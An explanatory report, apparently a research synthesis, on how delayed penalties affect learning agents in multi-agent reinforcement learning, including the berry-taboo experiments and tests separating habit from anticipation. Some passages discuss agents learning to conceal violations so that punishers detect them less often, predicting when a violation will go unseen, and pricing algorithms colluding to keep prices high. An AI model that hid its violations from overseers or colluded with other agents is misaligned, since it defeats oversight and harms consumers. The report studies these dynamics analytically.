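# Do after-the-fact penalties shape how learning agents behave among other agents?

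## What is an after-the-fact penalty, and how can it affect an earlier choice?

An after-the-fact penalty, or sanction, is a loss an agent incurs because of something it has already done. Examples include a speeding fine, a one-star review, a suspended account and a refusal to trade with somebody who cheated last time. In each case, the agent was able to act before being penalized. Such penalties matter for AI wherever agents with different owners share an environment, such as self-driving cars from rival companies on the same road, because no single party controls all the agents.

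A penalty comes after the act it punishes, so it can change behavior only by affecting later choices or which agents remain to make them. A human driver might drive differently for fear of another fine. In an artificial agent, some specific mechanism must connect the penalty to its effect on behavior, and researchers understand this mechanism best in agents that learn by reinforcement.

### Learning from reward

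In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns by trial and error, without being told which action was right. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, so learning means changing the network's weights.

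Training aims at reward over the long run. The usual measure is the discounted return,

$$Z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward loses weight by this factor for each step it lies in the future: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The designer fixes $\gamma$ as part of the task, and the agent does not learn it.

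The agent cannot see the future, so many methods have it learn estimates of the return. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on with its policy. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. This is how a later penalty comes to bear on an earlier act. Suppose an agent steals an apple and loses 20 points ten steps later. In the simplest methods each step brings an update of the form

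$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate and $s', a'$ are the next situation and action. The loss first lowers the estimate for the step just before it. The next time the agent passes that way, the lowered estimate pulls down the one before, and so on back to the theft. After enough repetitions stealing has a low value at the moment of choice, and the agent does something else.

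None of this requires the agent to represent a punishment as such. So a drop in thefts does not show anticipation, meaning that the agent chose differently because it predicted a penalty. The agent may only have a habit formed by past penalties.

### Several learners who can sanction one another

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learners share an environment, and each adjusts its policy to raise its own long-run reward. The standard model is the Markov game. At each step, each player $i$ gets its own partial observation of the state $s$, chooses an action $a_i$ and receives a reward $r_i$, which can depend on everyone's actions. The state then changes, partly by chance.

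Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, add sanctions to this model. Each state has a set of pairs $(i,j)$ in which player $i$ can punish player $j$. On a motorway, for example, you could punish any driver within earshot of your horn. Player $i$ chooses whether to punish. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. This is a strong convention, because it treats every driver who could honk at you but doesn't as approving of your driving.

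The model also specifies what each player sees. In the public version, all players receive a record of each opportunity to punish, the decision taken, and the context, meaning what the potential punisher had observed. In the private version, an agent learns only from the events it witnesses. The context need not include the violation itself. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of scolding a child with chocolate all over its face for stealing a cookie, without having seen the theft. Agents in their simulated worlds take on the colour of the berry they last planted and turn grey when they eat, so a passing agent can usually recognise a free-rider.

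A sanction can also work indirectly, carrying no negative reward at the time but making later rewards rarer or slower. In the same simulations, one agent can hit another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and subtracts 10 points. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit. Reputation works even less directly. It is a record or score of past conduct that changes how others treat an agent later, including others who never encountered the original violation.

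In this setting, a norm is a classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved that a group backs with sanctions. Only this classification and the sanctions behind it make an act a violation. Compliance means avoiding the disapproved acts, and enforcement means penalising others who commit them. An agent has to learn the two separately, so it may learn only one.

### Penalties and prevention

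Prevention makes an act impossible or blocks it before it takes effect. In a game, prevention removes an action from the agent's options, while a penalty leaves the options alone and changes the return that follows. Older research on rule-governed software agents calls prevention "regimentation". *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a closed road as an example of prevention and contrasts it with a fine for a traffic violation.

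Prevention looks plainly better where it is possible. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared prevention with after-the-fact penalties in CoordX World, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on language models. With a strict software check on every action, no crime took effect in any run. The researchers designed the check themselves, but its design nearly guarantees this result, since a refused action cannot become a crime.

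A check can refuse a call to the "punch" tool, but it cannot judge whether a permitted message misleads its reader. When a looser setting allowed a limited number of intimidations, agents in one run turned to punching after they used up the allowance. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that hard constraints need somebody able to program the agent or build the barrier, and that some rules ought to give way in an emergency, as when a driver has good reason to speed. A norm that agents can break allows for such exceptions. For example, a passenger can board a train without a ticket and then owe a fine. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also favours sanctions because they promote compliance while preserving the agents' autonomy.

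Some measures both penalize past misuse and prevent more of it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes among sanctions the loss of a tool or communication channel, and temporary or permanent exclusion. An agent that loses a tool after misusing it is penalized, but it also can't misuse the tool again. If violations then fall, the reason may be the lost access rather than anything the agent learned.

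Who imposes the penalty also matters. A designer can write it into the learning process. Idowu and colleagues describe an example from Chica and colleagues, in which pricing programs on competing platforms learned to keep prices high together without any agreement. Chica and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell nearly to zero as they increased the penalty. This kind of penalty has a fixed trigger, and no other agent has to spend effort imposing it.

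A penalty from another agent depends on that agent's policy. The punisher has to be close enough, recognise the violation and have enough incentive to punish it. It may also punish for reasons unrelated to a norm. In Vinitsky and colleagues' study, for example, agents zap one another to get at the berries. Evidence from designer-set penalties can therefore help show whether learners respond to penalties, but not whether other agents would impose them.

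Sun and colleagues built something in between. Their world has no police, and the compliant agents boycott the others. A detector flags violators, and each compliant agent $i$ trains on an altered reward,

$$R'_i = R_i - B \times (\text{average observed reward of the flagged agents}),$$

where $B$ sets the strength of the boycott. An agent with this reward gains when violators earn less. The designer supplies the motive to punish, but the violator feels the penalty only through what the others do. The scheme also presupposes a compliant majority, which the experiments set at 80%.

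### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a violation brings an immediate gain $g$. With probability $p$ a penalty of size $F$ follows, $d$ steps later, and the rest of the agent's future stays the same. The violation then changes the expected return by $g - p\,\gamma^d F$, so it is unprofitable when

$$p\,\gamma^d F > g.$$

Deterrence is a reduction in violations because agents expect a penalty. The inequality gives the condition under which it would work on an agent that maximises its expected discounted return. Take $g = 5$, $F = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.99$:

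| Delay in steps | Weight of the penalty ($\gamma^d$) | Chance of penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 137 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.13 | none suffices |

If the penalty comes more than 137 steps later, it no longer outweighs the gain, even if it is certain. At 200 steps, its discounted value has fallen from 20 to about 2.7, so better detection cannot help. A larger penalty or a more patient agent could. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a penalty 200 steps away needs only about a 0.31 chance of occurring to outweigh the gain. Delay is also why a quick penalty from others can be useful when the natural harm comes late, as in an experiment with a berry whose poison has a delayed effect.

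People also discount future punishments. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016) estimates that offenders have an average annual discount factor of 0.74, using a collective pardon in Italy that changed the sentences they faced. At that rate, a punishment five years away carries about 22% of the weight of the same punishment today. A reinforcement learner's designer sets its discount factor, and a value chosen for other reasons can determine which penalties have any chance of working.

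The gain $g$ is measured against the best permitted alternative. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which founded the economics of crime, assumes that a person offends if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If stealing yields 5 and honest foraging yields 4, then $g$ is 1, and an immediate penalty of 20 deters theft if its probability exceeds 0.05. Improving the honest option lowers $g$, so it can deter theft as effectively as a fine. A fine below the threshold works as a price, because the agent can pay it and keep stealing.

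If punishers make mistakes and a compliant agent also suffers the penalty with probability $q$, the condition becomes $(p-q)\,\gamma^d F > g$, because violating raises the chance of the penalty by only $p-q$. If punishers penalize compliant agents as often as violators, then $p = q$ and a penalty of any size fails to deter.

An agent can also lower $p$ by concealing a violation so that those who penalise detect it less often. In the example with no delay, a chance of 0.4 makes stealing a losing choice. If hiding the theft halves that chance without otherwise reducing the agent's reward, the expected penalty drops to 4 and stealing becomes worthwhile again. An agent facing penalties can therefore learn either to comply or to conceal its violations, and the inequality gives no reason to expect one over the other.

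For exclusion, $F$ is what the agent would have earned while excluded. An agent that earns 1 point per step at $\gamma = 0.99$ loses about 22 points of discounted return from a 25-step exclusion and 100 from a permanent one. An agent loses nothing if it earns nothing or its game is about to end.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did this kind of calculation for their own simulation. An offender gained 80 units of Influence, a quantity within the game, from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported about one crime in three. The expected loss was therefore about 69 units if proof was certain and about 34 with witness evidence, which proved just under half of reports in the calculation. Both were smaller than the gain. With certain proof, the expected loss would have outweighed the gain once agents reported about 38% of crimes, so the main problem was the low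 reporting rate.

When a penalty alters an agent's whole future, $g$ and $F$ are hard to separate. Sun and colleagues instead use a more general condition, which compares entire returns. Every agent should expect at least as high a return from a compliant policy as from a defiant one, given how the others behave.

### Why satisfying the condition is not enough

The inequality gives the best choice for an agent that already knows $p$, $F$ and $d$, but a learner has to discover these values by committing violations.

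Suppose a violation gains $g = 5$ points and draws a penalty of $F = 20$ points with probability $p = 0.3$ and no delay. A violation then loses 1 point on average, but seven in ten gain 5 points and the other three lose 15. Because the outcomes vary so much, an agent would need roughly 340 violations before the average stood two standard errors below zero. An agent that tries the act once in a hundred episodes would need about 34,000 episodes. An agent that happens to meet two early penalties may instead drop the act and never discover that the penalty has since been removed.

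Pignatelli and colleagues separate two problems. Exploration is the problem of finding informative experiences in the first place, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or penalty. Researchers often find it hard to tell which of the two has failed. Credit assignment gets harder with delay, because the agent makes many irrelevant decisions between the act and its consequence. Most methods use recency as a rule of thumb, so they assign much of the blame to whatever the agent did just before the penalty. An agent that steals an apple and is zapped forty steps later, while walking by the river, may learn to avoid the river.

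Language models trained by reinforcement learning have a coarse version of this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for tasks in which a model acts over 10 to 100 or more turns and receives a single score at the end. Some common training methods apply that score equally to everything the model wrote. If the task fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, only four of which address several agents.

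More data does not always fix this. Zhang proves that when something hidden influences both the action and the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from a record of texts, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent violates a rule exactly when nobody is watching, but its log doesn't record whether anybody was. The log would contain no penalties and look the same whether watchers punish every violation they see or nobody punishes anything.

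The other agents are learning too, so from any one agent's point of view the environment keeps changing. This difficulty is known as non-stationarity, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a general survey, cites a specialised survey on it. The value of $p$ therefore changes too, since it depends on how often others currently punish.

Suppressing an act can change $p$. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, each agent learns from public sanctions to predict what the group will punish, and its reward favours punishing accordingly. Once the group has suppressed an act, the agents stop seeing examples of it and may forget that the group punishes it. When the predictors kept learning throughout training, the group's total reward rose early and then quickly decayed, so the researchers froze the predictors after a fixed number of steps in their main experiments. They could not establish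 for certain that forgetting caused the decay. Another possible cause is that cooperative agents were punished while the norm was still forming.

### Three routes from a penalty to later conduct

So far the penalty has worked by changing an agent's weights. The effect of this learning in weights lasts even after the agent has lost every record of the event, because the agent continues to act using the changed network. This kind of learning requires training on experience that includes penalties, so a fine cannot work this way on a model whose weights are no longer updated.

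Agents built on language models can also learn in context, where the weights stay fixed and behaviour changes only through what the agent reads in its prompt or memory. The text may be an announcement, such as "a reported crime is always proven" in one of the prompts that Hyland-Wood and colleagues used, or a record that this agent was penalised an hour ago. An announcement can deter an agent that has never been penalised, so testing its effect is different from testing whether a record of a past penalty changes the conduct of an agent that has already offended.

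The deterrence condition fits this route only loosely. A language model reading about a fine has no designer-set discount factor $\gamma$ and need not be maximising anything that the fine reduces. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suspect that deterrence in such agents depends more on the goals stated in the prompt than on what happens to the agent. That seems plausible for an agent instructed to engage in conflict, which is the case they studied, but less obviously true of agents in general.

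The effect also ends when the text leaves the agent's context. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran language-model agents for 15 rounds and kept only each agent's five most recent rounds in its context. By round 9, an agent can no longer see an event from round 3 unless its own later output repeated it.

The last way a penalty can reduce violations involves no learning. After a report in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the environment may penalize an agent by removing it, and the agent then earns zero for the rest of the run. If two of ten agents break the rules and both are removed, violations fall to zero even though the other eight behave exactly as before. Agents can also learn from removal, if they are trained on the lost rewards or if the remaining agents read about it, but the fall in violations is not evidence that they did.

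*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a design for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. Its agents may not remember earlier sessions, so the design does not rely on deterrence alone. For agents without memory, it uses sanctions to contain harm. Limiting how fast an agent can contribute slows the harm, and suspending its privileges caps the damage. At higher sanction levels, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause, repair and reinstate the agent. If the agent behaves better after that, the improvement comes from the operator's repair.

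An experimenter can separate the routes with fairly simple controls. They can test for learning in weights by clearing the agent's memory, switching off the penalties and checking whether the restraint persists. They can test for learning in context by deleting only the sentence about the penalty. For removal, they can compare the remaining agents' violation rate with those same agents' earlier rate, since the total number of violations will fall whether or not any agent has learned.

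## Do agents trained from scratch learn to avoid what others punish?

Agents trained from scratch can learn to avoid what others punish, if the other agents have a reason to punish and can easily tell whom to punish. Most of the evidence comes from one simulation. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a world with a berry whose poison takes effect late. Agents could gain by punishing one another for eating certain berries, and the researchers varied which berries, if any, this applied to.

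### A world with one poisonous berry

Each population has 12 agents, and each agent has its own neural network with random starting weights. Eight of the 12 play in each 1,000-step episode. The grid is 33 by 12 squares, and each agent sees a 15-by-15 window of coloured pixels around itself. An agent can move, turn and fire a beam at a nearby agent. The networks start with no representation of a rule or a punishment, and must learn even how to reach a berry.

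Berries come in 24 colours, and an agent gets 4 points for eating one. The pink ones are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, every further berry earns it only 1 point. Berries grow back quickly, so the agents hardly compete for food, and an agent that eats a pink berry harms only itself. This makes deterrence unusually easy. Agents can still learn from the penalty to avoid pink berries, but they have little temptation to eat them because they can eat another colour instead. A driver, by contrast, gains time by speeding.

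The researchers can make a berry taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a preprint of the same study, explain that agents able to see their own marks would find the credit assignment problem trivial. The mark also changes what a hit with the beam pays:

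| Target | Agent that fires | Agent that is hit | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

These payoffs are the same in the preprint and the published article. A hit also clears the mark. Fifteen points is almost as much as an agent gets from four berries, so hunting marked agents is worthwhile for the hunter. Even a correct hit lowers the group's total score, and the group recovers the loss only if agents go on to eat about seven more berries at 4 points that would otherwise have brought 1.

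Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world. In the "no rules" condition, no berry is taboo, so nobody carries a mark and hitting anyone loses points. In the "important rule" condition, the pink berry is taboo. In the "silly rule" condition, the pink berry and one harmless berry are both taboo, with the same mark and payoffs. They trained 5 populations without rules and 15 in each of the other conditions, for about a billion steps.

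### Why a hit teaches what poison does not

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. In both conditions with a rule, agents soon spent less time poisoned than those without rules. Once the early learning was over, the groups with a rule also earned more reward in total, even after subtracting what they lost to punishing.

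Discounting does not explain the difference. The discount factor was 0.99. Suppose an agent eats a berry every five steps, and eats a pink one early in an episode. From step 100 on, it loses 3 points every five steps to the poison, a total of about 22 points when discounted to the moment of eating. A hit from the beam ten steps after eating takes away about 32 points, discounted the same way. Both losses are far larger than the 4 points the berry gives, so an agent that estimated them correctly would avoid pink berries in either case.

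The agent has difficulty finding out which berry is poisonous. In the 100 steps before the poison acts, it eats about 20 other berries, any of which could be to blame, and makes dozens of moves. In the ten steps before a hit, it eats one or two berries. The poison's effect is also less clear, because the agent gets no negative reward from it and its berries just bring less than they used to. A hit is a single loss of 35 points, which stands out.

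Two details of the set-up make the poison even harder to learn about. The researchers say the poison does not wear off within an episode, so only the first pink berry does any damage. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats 200 berries eats about eight pink ones, and seven of them do no further harm. The networks also trained on sequences of 100 steps, which are too short to include both a pink berry and the first reward it spoils. The lost reward can therefore influence the earlier choice to eat the berry only through the agent's estimates of future return, and only if the network still retains some trace of the berry.

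A taboo avoids these problems without teaching the agents about poison. They learn only that they tend to get hit after eating a pink berry. Köster and colleagues compare this with the custom of soaking maize in an alkaline solution before eating it. It prevents long-term damage to health, but many people who follow the custom don't know why it works.

The clearest evidence that the agents learned from penalties is that they came to avoid the harmless taboo berry in the silly-rule condition. Eating it earns 4 points and does no harm later, so their only reason to avoid it is that others punish them for it.

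### Enforcement comes before compliance

At the start of training the agents act at random, so they hit one another whether or not anyone has eaten anything forbidden. An agent is then about as likely to be penalized after a violation (probability $p$) as without one (probability $q$), so the hits can't deter anyone yet.

Agents first learn to stop hitting unmarked agents, which lowers $q$. This is easy to learn because the shooter immediately loses 20 points for each such hit. They learn it fastest in the world without rules, where no hit is ever rewarded. In the two conditions with a rule, hits on marked agents then rise steeply. This takes more skill, since a punisher has to notice the odd colour, get close, turn and fire. As punishers improve, $p$ rises. The agents start eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits on marked agents decline along with the violations. Enforcement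 can work even when it is far from perfect. If the hit comes ten steps after the meal, $p$ needs to exceed $q$ by only about one in eight to outweigh all 4 points that a berry gives.

The time agents spend marked declines steadily through training. This could be because they learn to avoid taboo berries, but it could also be because they get better at punishing, since a hit removes the mark. Köster and colleagues therefore also counted the taboo berries eaten, and that number fell too.

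To check whether punishment came before avoidance, the researchers compared how much each population punished in the first fifth of training with how long its agents spent poisoned in the second fifth. With the important rule alone, populations that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later ($r = -0.79$, $p = 0.0004$). With the silly rule added, the relation was weaker and could be chance ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$). This published correlation is weaker than the one in the preprint ($r = -0.5$, $p = 0.057$). Köster and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the silly rule pushed all populations towards heavy early punishing, which left less variation between them and made a correlation harder to detect.

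In a running population every agent reacts to all the others, so the researchers also tested agents alone. They copied each agent at 20 points in training, switched off learning and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. They then counted the steps, up to 30, until the copy ate the berry or fired at the marked agent. Agents from both conditions with rules avoided the pink berry, unlike agents trained without rules. Agents trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry. They kept away from the pink berry more, and fired at marked agents sooner, than agents trained with only the important rule.

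These agents avoided the berry even in an empty room, where nobody could punish them. Their avoidance had become a response to the berry itself, which fits a habit at least as well as a prediction of punishment.

The link between early punishing and later avoidance also appears when agents are tested alone, strongly with the important rule alone ($r = -0.86$, $p < 0.0001$) and uncertainly with the silly rule ($r = -0.46$, $p = 0.085$). This is better evidence that the skills develop in that order than that one causes the other. A population whose networks happen to learn quickly would punish well early and avoid poison well later, even if neither skill helped the other. Testing agents alone doesn't rule this out, because each of the 15 data points still represents a separate population. A more direct test would place some untrained agents among skilled punishers and others among clumsy ones,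 then compare how soon each group learns the taboo.

### How a useless rule can help

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which defines it as a rule that brings no direct material benefit to other agents when one agent follows it. One of the paper's examples is from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men put only dark feathers on their arrows. Others mocked the one man who used bright feathers, although bright arrows presumably fly just as well. By this definition even the rule against pink berries is silly, since it protects only the eater. Köster and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for rules with no direct effect on anybody's welfare. Such rules are also useful for testing agents. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses arbitrary norms because an agent can't already know them.

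In the 2018 model, silly rules help by giving members of a group information. Members know the rules but not how many of the others will punish violations, and membership benefits them only if more than half will. Each interaction shows a member whether one more bystander punishes violations. Silly rules add more of these interactions with nothing important at stake, so members can learn about the group while losing little.

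Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which 60% were punishers, but made members unsure enough of that share that meeting a single non-punisher lowered their estimate from 60% to 40%. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, and signalling a readiness to punish reduced payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups survived 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even those that survived lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, which made leaving the sensible choice, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. When members were already confident about one another, silly rules only lowered their payoffs, and groups collapsed if the loss was large enough.

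The agents in the berry world don't yet know how to punish, which is a more basic problem than doubt about their neighbours. Agents with two taboo berries instead of one break more taboos early in training, and they punish more. Later, they eat fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, although their world contains twice as many kinds of taboo berry, and they spend less time poisoned.

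The group's total return was also higher with the silly rule for part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the two conditions in each. The difference was significant in the fourth period ($t(28) = 3.94$, $p = 0.0005$), the fifth ($t(28) = 3.26$, $p = 0.003$) and the sixth ($t(28) = 2.43$, $p = 0.022$). The first two results remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. The preprint reports the same three test results but numbers the periods third to fifth, probably because the numbering changed.

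The researchers attribute the advantage to a difference between enforcement and compliance. An agent that has learned to chase, aim at and hit a violator can do so whichever berry was eaten. To comply, an agent must recognise a forbidden berry before eating it, and learning to recognise one taboo berry doesn't help it recognise another. Every violation of the silly rule therefore gives punishers practice that they also use against agents that eat pink berries. Those agents are hit faster and more reliably, so they learn to avoid pink sooner. However, each correct hit for eating a harmless berry lowers the group return by 20 points.

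The claim about enforcement is nearly true by construction. Eating either taboo berry leaves the same mark, so a punisher faces the same task in both cases, and the skill that transfers is hitting discoloured agents. Without such a mark, recognising the violation can be the hard part, and it differs enough between rules that practice at spotting speeding cars is little help in spotting plagiarism.

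The claim about compliance is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A network that has learned to avoid one berry by its colour has also learned that berry colour matters, which could make the second taboo easier to learn. Some of the benefit of the silly rule would then come from practice at complying. The agents' quicker attacks on marked agents in the empty room favour the researchers' explanation but don't rule this one out.

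### What the designers supplied

The designers, not the agents, chose the taboo, set the rule for who had broken it and made punishing worthwhile. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare their world to medieval Iceland, where an official declared what was unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced it. They also say they have not shown that punishment would evolve, because they gave their agents a large reward for punishing.

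Every agent that eats a taboo berry gets a mark, no other agent does, and the mark stays until another agent hits the bearer. Agents can fire at the wrong target, but they never face a false accusation or a disputed case. A violator can do little to hide except stay out of sight. Agents that must learn which acts to punish, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, face a harder problem.

The reward for punishing matters even more. Without it, the shooter would lose 20 points for every hit. In some worlds an agent might recover those points later because its neighbours behave better, but here what they eat doesn't affect its own food. Nothing else in the environment gives it a reason to punish. The world without rules removes both the marks and the reward, so it can't show what agents would do with marks but no reward.

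The designers also set the 20-point penalty for hitting an unmarked agent. Köster and colleagues interpret it as a substitute for a second layer of punishment, aimed at those who punish without cause. The simulation has no such layer, so here too the designers supplied a penalty that a real group would have to impose itself.

### The 2020 version and later studies

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, has further results but reports the same payoffs and the same three $t$ values as the published article. The two papers evidently describe the same main runs, so the earlier one does not count as a separate replication.

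It does show individual populations over time. In some populations with only the important rule, agents that had learned to hit only marked targets later went back to hitting unmarked ones at a high rate. No population with the silly rule relapsed in this way. Such a relapse raises $q$ and so weakens the lesson for everybody. The researchers leave the cause open and note that such instabilities are common in deep reinforcement learning. One possible cause is that successful deterrence leaves punishers with few violators to practise on. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect something similar of their own agents, which may forget a norm once nobody breaks it.

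The researchers also varied the number of agents in an episode from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28 and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. Each change affected how much the silly rule helped ($p = 0.02$, $0.04$ and $0.004$). The rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to trace, but the increase was not steady, and the benefit peaked at the default group size of eight. They measured the benefit in the part of training where the default settings had already shown an advantage. They regard that choice as independent of the question, but it could bias the comparison in favour of the default settings.

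Even in the default world, the silly rule raised total return only in the middle of training, although its effect on poisoning lasted. Köster and colleagues offer two possible reasons in their 2020 paper. Enforcing a pointless rule may continually reduce return, and agents may avoid poison in crude ways, such as moving more slowly and so eating less of everything.

Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested the general approach in *Altared Environments*, where 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each agent is tempted to leave the planting to others, because planting earns nothing. Berries ripen faster the more one colour dominates, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. A hit costs its target 10 points. In one condition, the environment gives agents a net 10 points for hitting anyone who has not planted red and takes away 10 for hitting anyone who has. The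 agents are not told this rule and have to infer it from the points they gain or lose by hitting. More than 95% of the berries ended up one colour. In another condition, with no rule and no points gained or lost by hitting others, the agents never settled on a colour.

So rewarding agents for enforcing a fixed rule also worked where breaking the rule was tempting, though several agents still planted other colours or none, and punishing largely stopped. A third condition added an "altar", a patch in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. With the altar, agents earned more throughout training, fewer shirked, and correct punishments kept increasing. The experiment included no silly rule, so it can't show whether such rules help.

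Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. They gave several standard kinds of learner a punishing action that also takes points from the punisher, and found that this often failed to bring about cooperation. In one of their games, two agents each gain 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. Most of the learners never punished effectively and kept taking each other's coins. Tang and colleagues also object to methods that reward agents directly for punishing, which they call "clearly unrealistic".

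Their own method uses a formula to set the punishment. Each agent learns to predict which actions by others hurt it most, gives up some of its own reward to punish those actions, and eases off if punishing has no effect. With this method, the two agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their joint reward reached 24.6, compared with 0.01 without the predictor. Agents can therefore learn to comply even when punishers aren't rewarded for punishing, but here the program makes agents punish whether or not punishing would have been worth learning.

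Tang and colleagues also compared the fine that should in theory produce cooperation with the fine that did so in training. In their simplest game, five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which the game triples and splits equally. A player gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so contributing loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a player $\delta$ for holding back, the player does better by contributing when $4\delta > 0.4$, that is, when $\delta$ is above 0.1. Punishing also takes points from the punisher. In training, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punisher's loss they tried, up to 1.4 points. A fine of 0.2, twice the break-even level, did so only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less. The researchers explain that a fine of 0.2 deters too weakly, and that the punisher's losses also make cooperation harder to learn.

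## How can anticipation of a penalty be told apart from habit?

An agent that no longer commits a punished act may be anticipating the penalty or acting from habit. Both kinds of agent would behave alike around others who punish the act. Once nobody punishes it, an agent that predicts penalties should commit the act again, while an agent acting from habit would keep avoiding it until further training changed the habit. In the poisonous-berry experiment, agents avoided taboo berries even in an empty room, which looks like habit.

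A learned value estimate, $Q(s,a)$, lies somewhere between anticipation and habit, because it is a prediction but only a single number. Suppose stealing gains 5 points and brings an immediate 20-point penalty with probability 0.4. The estimate for stealing then settles 3 points below the estimate for not stealing, since $5 - 0.4 \times 20 = -3$. It would settle at the same level if stealing itself lost 3 points and nobody punished it. The estimate contains no separate information about who punishes, how often, how heavily or why, so when one of those changes, the agent can't recalculate it and has to steal again to see what happens.

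An agent with an explicit forecast would represent these quantities separately. It might predict that a particular neighbour will see the theft and respond. If it learned that the penalty had dropped to 10 points, it could work out that stealing now gains 1 point on average, and it would start stealing without any new experience of being penalised.

### Four tests

To test whether an agent anticipates a penalty or acts from habit, an experimenter can switch off its learning, so that it can't adjust by trial and error, and then change the situation.

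| Change | Habit | Learned value estimate | Explicit forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the punishers | Restraint continues | Restraint continues, unless training included scenes without punishers | Violations return once the agent can tell that the punishers have gone |
| Halve the penalty and signal the change | No effect | No effect, unless the signal accompanied smaller penalties in training | Violations return if they now pay |
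| Block the punisher's view | No effect | An effect only with barriers like those in training | An effect even with a new kind of barrier |
| Force a violation, then hand back control | The agent carries on as usual | The agent prepares for the penalty if it met this situation in training | The agent prepares even if the situation is new |

The middle column is troublesome because a network that trained both with and without watchers can learn a low value for stealing in front of a watcher and a high value for stealing alone. It would then pass a simple version of the third test without modeling what a watcher does. The experimenter therefore needs an arrangement that never occurred in training, such as a watcher behind a new kind of screen. An agent that passes this version can also predict when a violation will go unseen, which makes concealment possible.

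The agent also has to be able to perceive the change in the penalty. If nothing it observes shows that the penalty is smaller, even a perfect forecaster will carry on as before, so its unchanged behaviour is not evidence of habit. An experimenter can easily reveal the change to an agent that reads by editing one number in its instructions, but this is much harder with an agent that sees only coloured squares or prices.

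### Retaliation among pricing algorithms

Economists have studied the forced violation in detail, using programs that set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. Every period, both sellers choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives two benchmarks for this market. Under ordinary competition, both sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each per period. If they maximised their joint profit, both would charge 1.925 and earn 0.338 each, but either could then earn more in the short run by undercutting the other.

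The sellers are Q-learning programs, which store their value estimates in a table. A seller sees only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible situations. Each situation has 15 possible prices, so each seller's table has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The sellers choose at random at first and experiment less over time. A session ends when each seller's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

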